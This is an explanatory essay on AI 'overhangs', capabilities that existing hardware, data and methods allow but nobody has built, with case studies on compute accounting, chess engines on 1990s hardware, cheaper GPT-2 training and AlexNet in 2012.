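# Why feasible AI advances go unbuilt, and how often a sudden leap was already possible

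## What it means for an AI model to be possible but unbuilt

dbrll's *ATTN/11*, a program from March 2026, trains a small transformer in five and a half minutes on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Google researchers published the design in 2017, about four decades after such minicomputers were new.

An *overhang* is a capability that existing hardware, data and methods would allow but that nobody has yet built, released or used. When somebody does use it, the result can look like a sudden leap even though every necessary input was available and affordable well before. Such a leap is a *realised overhang*. The distinction matters most to people who forecast AI, because they could, at least in principle, have foreseen a leap that needed no new inputs. The PDP-11 program reveals an overhang of forty years or none at all,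 depending on what "would allow" means, and writers on AI have not agreed on that.

### Competing uses of the word

*Hardware overhang*, a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, describes a world in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when somebody writes the software. Owners could switch those computers to the new program, so the first powerful system would probably run as many copies from the start. If the software is written while computers are still expensive, powerful AI stays expensive and rare for a time.

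LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry on an online forum, attributes the unused potential to inefficient algorithms. The computers may already be busy, but a better algorithm could suddenly get far more out of them. The entry's example is a production-planning benchmark that became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms the remaining factor of 43,000. The gain in chess is smaller, and *Measuring hardware overhang* puts the benefit of modern algorithms there at a hundredfold in computing power, or ten years.

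Writers also use "overhang" for models that are already finished. Willison's *4 items tagged “jackclark”* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in March 2023 that neither OpenAI nor the firms deploying GPT-4 knew the full extent of what it could do when it was released. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the term differently, for the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical customers do with them. Among subscribers on one ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as much. OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy, and because it sells reasoning, it has an interest in describing low use as a gap. In the same month, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) changed the definition again, from how people use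 AI to the value they get from it.

Clark was describing gaps in knowledge that nobody could have listed at the time, while OpenAI is describing habits that its heaviest users have already dropped.

People disagree about how much ability lies unused in finished models. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a forum post, argues that companies race to the next model before they understand the last one, so better prompts, further training and better surrounding software would draw out much more. Several commenters disagreed. One pointed to Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2025, which scored 67% on a software repair test with only a bare command-line tool, against 74% for the higher published result. That is a small gain from elaborate surrounding software, though companies had already put more effort into coding than into any other skill. Another commenter proposed testing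 whether the best models from six, twelve or eighteen months earlier could match today's if people got the most out of them.

Given this variety, the complaint in *Taboo “compute overhang”* that people use the term differently seems fair. The author's friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which the author thought a useless concept. The post recommends avoiding the term or defining it on every use, and suggests defining an overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* similarly asks how fast leading labs could raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. The meaning has kept changing, and Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, applies the plural to gaps that advancing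 models leave behind them. The paper suggests that a slower pace would suit the labs by giving them time to close those gaps.

The broad definition at the start covers spare hardware, wasteful methods and neglected models. Because it is so broad, we have to specify for each case whether the advance was unbuilt, unreleased or unused.

### Four dates for one system

A system's *feasible date* is the earliest date at which somebody could have built it with the inputs then available. The other three dates are when it *first worked*, when its makers *released* it to outsiders, and when people *noticed* what it could do. The system is possible but unbuilt between its feasible date and the date it first worked. The *release lag* is the time between first working and release, when the system exists but outsiders cannot use it. After release, people may still not notice what it can do.

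Three of the four dates can be found in records. For the PDP-11 transformer, dbrll had a working program by 4 March 2026 and published the code, and Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) brought it to a wider audience on 29 March. The "noticed" date is harder to pin down for larger systems, because a model like GPT-4 has many abilities. People may notice one in the first week and another two years later, so each ability needs its own date.

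No record shows when an AI model first became feasible, so someone has to reconstruct the date. It can be no earlier than when the last necessary input became available. Even with fast computers, a system is not feasible if its training text does not exist yet or if it would cost more than anyone could pay. The reconstruction therefore starts with how much the system would have cost.

### Counting the computation

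A neural network contains adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring its error and changing the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Computation is counted in *FLOP*, or single arithmetic operations, and *training compute* is the total number that a training run uses.

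A standard approximation gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four.

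ATTN/11 has 1,216 parameters and trains for 350 steps on sequences of eight digits, or 2,800 tokens. The formula gives about 20 million FLOP. The model learns to reverse the order of the eight digits. The old machine could train a transformer, but only one that nobody needed, because a programmer in 1975 could have reversed the digits with a few lines of ordinary code.

### Runnable, trainable, findable

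A small language model makes a better test. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes running modern language models on a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory, which the company bought for £118.88. A model with 260,000 parameters, which writes simple children's stories, produced 39 tokens (word fragments) a second, faster than most people read. A model with 15 million parameters produced about one token a second. EXO Labs estimated that a model with a billion parameters would produce 0.0093 tokens a second, or nearly two minutes per token.

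So the story-writing model was *runnable* in 1998, meaning that hardware of the time could have run the finished system. Training it then would have been much harder. The training run covered 100,000 steps of 128 passages, each 512 tokens long, or about 6.6 billion tokens. By the formula, that is roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP, half a billion times as much computation as the PDP-11 program needed. A single modern graphics processor finished the run in about ten minutes. The Pentium II would have needed about sixteen years at the rate at which it generated text. A program written for training might have used the chip better, but Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* gives the chip's speed as 350 megahertz, and even at one operation per clock cycle the training would have taken eleven months.

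A system is *trainable* at a given date if the hardware and data of the time could have produced it. One household PC could not practically have done so, but a thousand sharing the work perfectly would have finished in under a week, even at the slower rate. Calling a system "trainable" therefore always assumes a particular budget.

The training data is a harder obstacle. The model learned from TinyStories, a collection that Eldan and Li (2023) made by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Nobody could have assembled that text in 1998, because the models that wrote it did not exist. A rich sponsor could perhaps have paid people to write something similar, but the reason to do so was not discovered until 2023. Eldan and Li found that models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write fluent stories if their training text was this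 simple, whereas earlier models with 125 million parameters, trained on ordinary text, rarely stayed coherent for long.

The strongest of the three tests is whether a system was *findable*, meaning that people of the time could also have discovered how to make it. The 1998 story-writer would have required the transformer and the idea of deliberately childish training text, neither of which was known then.

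A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* objected that saying we already have enough hardware for human-level AI is almost empty without some limit on ideas, because with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train it. Another commenter suggested asking instead how likely it is that researchers are one or a few easy-to-find insights away from a much more efficient method. This version is useful but imprecise, as the same commenter admitted, because even somebody who knew every possible design would be unsure how long researchers would take to find the good ones. Unlike runnable and trainable dates, which can be calculated, a findable date is a judgement about probability, so a single year is too precise.

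### How much a better method is worth

New methods bring the trainable date forward by making training cheaper. The usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same performance. For example, the gain is 5 if an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰. If the price of computation halves every two years, a gain of 5 lowers the cost of training as much as waiting about 4.6 years for cheaper computers.

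Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to compare improvements made to a model after its main training. They score a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C. One of their cases is Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original run. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used about twenty times the training compute, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. This figure does not carry over to other tasks, such as writing prose, where a calculator helps little.

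A gain in efficiency also may not hold at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old method's result at compute C. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers displaced, and compared them by *pretraining loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. A method whose advantage grows with compute is a *scale-dependent improvement*.

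This affects feasible dates. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at small scales, while an earlier estimate had put the total gain at 22,000-fold. If they are right, someone in 2012 who knew the later methods could not have done 22,000 times more with the same machines, because most of the gain was out of reach until more powerful computers were available. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument weighty but not conclusive, because the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the largest models to which the result is extrapolated.

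The general rate of improvement is no more certain. The same article's guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If a system needed a hundred times as much compute as its would-be builders could afford, better methods would close that gap in two years at the tenfold rate, a little over one year at fiftyfold, and almost seven years at twofold. Any feasible date calculated from such a rate is therefore uncertain by the same range.

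### Why nobody built it, and the trouble with hindsight

A findable system might go unbuilt for any of four reasons. The inputs may exist, but nobody with the money will fund a project that might fail. There may be too few people with the right skills, or those people may be busy with something else. Those who could build the system may have an incentive not to, as when a company holds back a product that would threaten its existing business. Or nobody may be looking in the right place.

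The rival explanation is that a necessary idea was missing. In that case the system was not findable, and idle computers don't show that anybody neglected an opportunity. The two explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards because, under either one, imitators would follow quickly once somebody showed that the system worked. Records from before the breakthrough are better evidence, such as an unfunded proposal or a working early version that nobody developed further.

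People looking back tend to conclude that an idea was neglected, because it looks obvious once it is known. The notes to ATTN/11 describe the transformer as "a fairly modest extension of a basic neural network", with only three new components, which is accurate as a description of the code. But someone in the 1970s would have faced many modest extensions, with nothing to indicate which one mattered. The notes also treat backpropagation as a given, though this training procedure became common practice only in the 1980s.

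Even dbrll, who knew exactly what to build, did not get to five and a half minutes on the first try. The first version would have needed about six and a half hours on the real machine, which dbrll called unacceptable by the standards of the 1970s, when users shared these computers and paid a lot for time on them. dbrll then cut the time by tuning the settings by hand and rewriting the program in low-level code, with help from modern software and AI tools. If a researcher of the time had listed 200 plausible extensions and given each one a single run of six and a half hours, the search would have taken 54 days of continuous machine time to find a program that only reverses eight digits.

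The same difficulty applies to claims about current models. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a sceptic asked for one useful thing that current models could do but that nobody was getting them to do. The post's author replied that failing to name an example proves little, since in three years people will know far more about what today's models can do, just as they now know more about the models of three years ago. That may well be right, but it means nobody can check the claim until then.

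## Chess on a 1994 desktop and GPT-2 for $73

Claims about older systems are easier to check because anyone can try newer, better methods on the old target. In August 2020 a forum user called hippke slowed down a modern chess program until it played no better than Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke concluded that a desktop computer from 1994 would have been fast enough to run the program at that level. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported matching GPT-2 with a training run that cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's own run in 2019.

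### Slowing down Stockfish

Chess programs look ahead by examining possible positions, called nodes. A faster computer examines more nodes in the time allowed, so limiting the nodes imitates a slower computer. hippke limited the nodes for Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, and had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs of known strength. The games gave an Elo rating for each speed. Elo is the standard scale of chess strength, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

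hippke then had to turn speeds into dates. Old benchmarks linked Stockfish's speed to a computer's MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and processor release dates linked MIPS to years. Stockfish dropped to Kasparov's 2,850 Elo at 68 MIPS. A 486 processor running at 100 MHz, which went on sale in 1994, manages about 70. hippke thought the figure for computing power was probably good to within 20% and the dates to within two years.

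So a desktop could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did. The same post also puts the overhang at about ten years, but that figure compares Stockfish with ordinary PC programs, which were much weaker than Deep Blue with its 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. No ordinary PC program passed the best humans until Shredder 9 did in about 2005, as hippke noted in a follow-up post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). The ten-year figure is taken where the gap is widest, where the older programs needed about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as Stockfish for the same rating. The gap is narrower on the 386 computers of the 1980s, since a very slow machine can't do much with any program.

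In the follow-up, hippke replaced MIPS with benchmarks of Stockfish itself on old processors. This moved the estimated date of hardware that could reach Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. PC programs of the time reached that level in about 2006, a gap of nine years. The first version, read the same way, had shown a gap of about fifteen years, according to hippke.

The numbers in the follow-up would also support a date earlier than 1997. Stockfish was rated 2,977 Elo when searching about 137,000 nodes per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 nodes a second, and the games that anchored the ratings allowed an average of 22.5 seconds per move, enough for about 140,000 nodes. By that arithmetic, Stockfish on a 1995 PC would have been stronger than Kasparov. But hippke warned that the match between speeds and years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, and ratings from games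 between programs correspond only loosely to human ratings. The evidence therefore supports only a rough date of the mid-1990s.

### Why nobody could have written it in 1994

Stockfish can run on a 486, but that doesn't show that programmers could have written it with only 486s to work on. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar point in July 2021 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment. He wanted to separate general improvements in software from adaptations to bigger computers. Some of the knowledge built into modern programs also came from large computers that had played enormous numbers of games or worked through every possible endgame. Christiano preferred to exclude any knowledge that earlier programmers could not have produced with the computing power available to them.

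Part of that is easy to remove. Tables of solved endgames now fill 140 terabytes, but they add only about 50 Elo, and hippke's 2021 tests didn't use them. Testing is harder to remove. Stockfish's developers check whether a code change helps by playing thousands of fast games, some lasting 30 seconds. A thousand test games at 15 minutes a side would have kept a 1995 Pentium PC busy for three weeks, and it would still have searched fewer nodes per move than a modern chip does in a 30-second game. A patient programmer could have made some of Stockfish's improvements this way, though probably not many by 1997.

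However, Stockfish 8 was not tuned for a 486. Its developers wanted to win competitions on current machines, at millions of nodes per move, and hippke suspected that they had not optimized its performance below that range. Rewriting the program for the old chip might make it a few times faster. The runnable date could therefore be somewhat earlier than hippke's experiment suggests, though the findable date is certainly later.

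The gap between the two dates is much larger for neural networks. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a program for the board game Go. On a single processor core, with almost no looking ahead, it plays at a strong amateur rank that older Go programs could not reach even on large clusters. But training its network on twenty-year-old hardware would be implausible. Stockfish 8 has no neural network, so hippke's result is a cleaner test of old hardware than most AI examples would be.

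hippke also tried the reverse experiment, an old program on new hardware, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The first attempt pitted Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which left hippke unable to say how much weaker it was. A closer match worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to hold its own against Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors had become only eight times faster in the meantime, so software had done in eight years what faster processors would have taken thirteen to do. These were all very fast games, and hippke had not yet confirmed the result for slower ones.

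*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a result similar to the chess one for programs that solve logic problems. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 computers did about as well as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers.

Chess shows that an overhang of a decade need not end in a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years, and hippke suspects that even this was an artefact of the rating list. Programmers realized the potential of the 1994 desktop through hundreds of small improvements, and by then everyone had a faster computer.

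### The price of a GPT-2

OpenAI's $43,000 is calculated from list prices for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, used for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. Karpathy's program, nanochat, took 3.04 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which rents for about $24 an hour. The two models perform similarly on CORE, which combines scores from 22 tests, including science questions and general knowledge. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the $73 run is listed at 0.2585 on nanochat's leaderboard. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy calculates that the cost of training a GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. Neither price includes earlier failed experiments.

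In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data without dividing up the 600-fold fall among them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guessed at a split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

600 = 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8

The 6 is for cheaper hardware. Computation per dollar has improved by about 30% a year, which compounds to about 6 times over seven years. The 5 is for better learning methods, such as a new optimiser, the rule for adjusting the network's parameters after each error. The 2.5 is for engineering that gets more useful work out of the same chip. The 8 is for better training text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from a far more carefully chosen collection of educational pages. Only the 6 is based on a measured trend. The other three are guesses that bring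 the product to the right total, made by someone who says he has never trained a language model and did not check the split in detail.

It has held up rather well. Seven months later, Patel and Han (2026) published *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which happens to test two of the four numbers. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model, starting with GPT-2's, and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or a 2025 recipe with 2019 text, and scored the results on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text had cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

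The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable and gives about 44. Byrnes's guesses for the same two items multiply to 40. If hardware did contribute a factor of 6, a factor of a little over 2 remains for engineering. That fits figures collected by a commenter on Byrnes's post, which show how much of their chips' theoretical speed large training runs achieve. The share was 30% in a 2019 run and between 38% and 55% in runs from 2022 onwards, so by this measure engineering had gained less than a factor of two.

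The split lets us estimate when a sponsor who had the 2026 methods and text from the start could first have trained a GPT-2 for $43,000. We exclude the cheaper hardware, and also the engineering, since much of it suits only recent chips. The remaining 40-fold saving equals 14 years of hardware progress if computation per dollar improves by 30% a year, or between 10 and 11 years if the price of computation halves every two years. That puts the date between 2005 and 2008.

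Most of that saving depends on better text, which was not available in 2005. Patel and Han point out that the newer collections start from copies of the whole internet and use trained classifiers to pick the pages that make models better. Without that text, only the fivefold gain is left, and the date moves to 2013 or 2014. The date by which someone could have found the method is later still, because the transformer appeared in 2017. Unless somebody could have invented it sooner, GPT-2 sat unbuilt for less than two years.

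nanochat had its own small overhang. By 14 March 2026, six weeks after the $73 run, the record for the same target stood at 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. At the same rental price that is about $40. Contributors had changed the training text and the number format used for the arithmetic, and some of the later gains seem to have come from an automated search for better settings. Nearly half the cost of a run that Karpathy had already spent a long time improving was still there to remove, on the same type of machine.

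### Twentyfold or 22,000-fold

GPT-2 is one model, and its cost fell partly because so many people worked on it. The broader estimates, which cover language models in general, differ by a factor of a thousand.

The largest comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They started from a standard formula for how a model's loss depends on its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. To account for better methods, they replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if newer models had more parameters and training tokens than they really did. They fitted this to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months,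 a roughly 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period.

That total is less certain than it looks, because the 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over the same years, a 14-month halving time would give a gain of only about 300-fold, while a 5-month one would give several million-fold.

The formula also applies the same yearly improvement to models of every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally and could not find it in small models. In an ablation study, they replaced individual parts of a small modern transformer with older equivalents and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. No single replacement raised the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave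 7.9. The improvements overlap, so multiplying figures from separate papers will overstate the total.

The rest had to come from scale. Old-style and new-style transformers, tested at up to 29 million parameters, improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so most of the remaining gain had to come from the transformer's lead over the LSTM, which widens with scale. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, that lead is about 77-fold, and at 2023 budgets of around 10²² FLOP it is 352-fold. At the 2023 scale, a better balance between model size and training data (the Chinchilla correction of 2022) multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would predict over ten years.

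Byrnes explains the discrepancy with a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Everybody switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invents nothing until 2025, while models keep growing. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with model size, so an analyst who measures against the LSTM will report rapid progress in methods over those seven years, even though there was none. One commenter doubted that this error affects the 2024 study, since its data include models from different years that used similar compute. Comparing those models would in principle expose the error, but the commenter conceded that later models are so consistently larger that the data are very noisy on this point.

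Ho and colleagues had tried versions of their formula in which the benefits of scale changed over time. Those versions fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose, so they could not tell from their data whether those benefits had changed. Anson Ho, the first author, later discussed the objection in an article for Epoch AI. According to Byrnes, Ho has minor quibbles with the paper by Gundlach and colleagues but mostly endorses it, including its main point about how scale dependence affects the 2024 method.

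The 3,360 is uncertain too, partly because it is extrapolated so far from tiny models. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap, as the team acknowledges. The figure could just as easily be too low, because the team counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold at large scale, and these gains were still rising.

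The finding about small models is much firmer, because the team could train those models rather than extrapolate. It also agrees with Patel and Han, whose 3.7-fold gain from six years of better recipes is modest too. Their 12-fold gain from text does not conflict with it, because Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training text and scored models by loss, while Patel and Han scored them on answering questions.

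### What this does to feasible dates

We should compare any gain in efficiency with how fast budgets were growing anyway. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. A developer whose methods are 4.1 times as efficient as everyone else's is therefore a year ahead, because rivals using the old methods will catch up in a year just by spending more on computation. The table uses this growth rate to convert each estimate into years.

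| Estimate | Gain | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, any size, 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 7.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, about 10²² FLOP | 3,360 | 5.8 |
| Patel and Han, 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 44 | 2.7 |

Perfect foresight about methods would therefore have given the developers of a small model a lead of two or three years. A group in 2012 with every technique of 2023 would have been about two years ahead of its rivals, rather than the seven years that the 22,000-fold figure implies. Careful selection of text would have extended the lead, if the group had enough text to select from.

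The 5.8 years for a large model apply only to somebody who already has 10²² FLOP available. Running the 4.1-fold trend backwards from 2023 gives a budget of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2012, and at that size most of the transformer's advantage disappears. Better ideas alone could not have produced a 2023 model on a 2012 budget. Its feasible date depends mainly on when somebody could and would pay for the chips. Better text may not bring the date forward much either. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful selection, because they can absorb mediocre text and do worse when trained dozens of times on a small, excellent collection.

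Scale-dependent improvements are also hard to find early. A researcher with a small budget might try a new method, see a 10% gain, and reasonably move on. Karpathy ran into a mild form of this problem with nanochat, where settings tuned on small models were wrong for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. If such methods exist, today's largest computers have an overhang that small experiments can't reveal.

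The long-run totals are unsuitable for models only a year or two old. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They estimated how much capability rises with training compute, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The range is 1- to 50-fold, mainly because they estimated the effect of compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave conflicting results. They had too little data to test whether the rate of decline depends on scale, and assumed it doesn't. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models that catch up with earlier leaders.

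*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines whether scale dependence spoils such yearly figures. Davidson asks whether AI systems could improve their successors very quickly on a fixed stock of chips, which is close to asking what better methods alone could have done with last year's hardware. Davidson agrees that scale dependence inflates the measured gain, but only to the extent that compute grows between the two models being compared. In one invented example, a company's 2026 model uses three times the compute of its 2025 model, and the new methods appear to be worth a factor of about 3.3, but are worth 2.5 when tested at the 2025 budget. The inflation is small over one year but enormous over eleven years in which compute grew by a factor of millions.

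That conclusion rests on Davidson's guess about how companies measure their progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would show whether it is right. If it is, the sixfold figure needs only a modest reduction. Without that reduction, the figure implies that a lab that had this year's methods a year ago would have been about 1.3 years ahead of its rivals. Across the figure's range of 1 to 50, the lead would be anywhere from zero to 2.8 years.

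## Image recognition in 2012

Image recognition jumped in a single contest, whereas chess programs used up their overhang through hundreds of small improvements. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet challenge, an annual test in which programs label photographs. Its top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among its five best guesses, was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a year or two, most computer vision researchers had switched to the same method.

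The headline figure slightly overstates AlexNet's performance. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that it came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a much larger collection of photographs. A single network trained only on the contest's own images had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the measure of error. But the contest had run only twice before, so that earlier rate is little more than a guess.

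### The ingredients and their dates

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which learns a set of filters (small grids of numbers) and slides each one across the image. At every position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. A high total means the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge or a patch of colour, is present there. Because the same filter covers the whole image, the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of it. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complicated shapes.

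Graphics chips suit this work because they were designed to calculate many parts of a picture at once. A filter's total at one position does not depend on its total at any other, so hundreds of small processing units can calculate totals at the same time.

The main ingredients arrived in this order:

- 1989: Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, traces the basic layout to Kunihiko Fukushima's work of 1979.
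- 2006–2007: Nvidia announced and released CUDA, which let people write general programs for its graphics chips. Until then, programmers had to disguise their calculations as drawing operations.
- 2009: Raina, Madhavan and Ng, in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. That was more parameters than AlexNet's 60 million, though their network learned from unlabelled data.
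- 2009: Fei-Fei Li's team released ImageNet, a collection that grew to 15 million labelled photographs.
- 2010: The first ImageNet contest gave entrants about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.
- 2010–2012: Hinton's group popularised two training tricks. Rectified linear units, which replace negative outputs with zero, made networks learn several times faster. Dropout, published in July 2012, switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training images. Schmidhuber finds forerunners of the two tricks in papers from 1969 and 1990.

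Krizhevsky and colleagues also wrote very fast code for the graphics chips and trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. They trained the network in about 90 passes through the training set, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Each card cost about $500 at launch.

### What LeCun's team could have done in 1989

The first ingredient was 23 years old by then. To find out how much of the later progress LeCun's team could have made immediately, Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022 and described the work in *Deep Neural Nets*, on the ICLR Blog Track. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images have probably not survived, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection, MNIST, to the same size.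 The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1%, close to the 5.0% that LeCun's team had reported.

Karpathy then added modern methods. A different way of scoring errors and a newer optimiser reduced the mistakes to 72. Training on copies of the digits shifted by one pixel reduced them to 43, and dropout combined with rectified linear units and longer training reduced them to 32. These changes would have lengthened the 1989 run from three days to about twelve, which would still have been practical. Digit recognition therefore had an overhang in 1989, because the same computer and images could have produced 60% fewer errors.

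After that, further gains were harder. Training on seven times as many images cut the mistakes from 82 to 54 with the old methods and from 32 to 24 with the new ones. Karpathy concluded that doing much better would have needed a larger network and a bigger computer.

Recognizing photographs required far more data and computation. AlexNet performs about 1.4 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) to label one image, and training takes roughly three times as many per image. Ninety passes through 1.2 million photographs therefore took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. (The formula 6ND gives only a twelfth of this, because a convolutional network uses each number in a filter at many positions.) LeCun's 1989 run used about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Running at the same speed, the workstation he used would have needed around 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

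*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) estimated that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that well-written code for graphics cards added another factor of 50 to 100. Together these would shorten a 60,000-year training run to between four and seven days, which is close to AlexNet's actual training time. The match is partly luck, but it shows that researchers could not have produced AlexNet in the 1990s, however strongly they believed in neural networks.

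### Two and four years earlier

The table gives a rough estimate of what a slightly earlier run would have cost. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that computing power per euro had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. The table applies that range backwards from two cards costing $1,000 in 2012.

| Year | Cost of cards for a run of 5–6 days | Length of a run on $1,000 of cards | Runs possible in a year on $1,000 of cards |
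|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1,000 | 5–6 days | about 66 |
| 2010 | $2,500–4,000 | 2–3 weeks | 17–26 |
| 2008 | $6,300–16,000 | 5–12 weeks | 4–10 |

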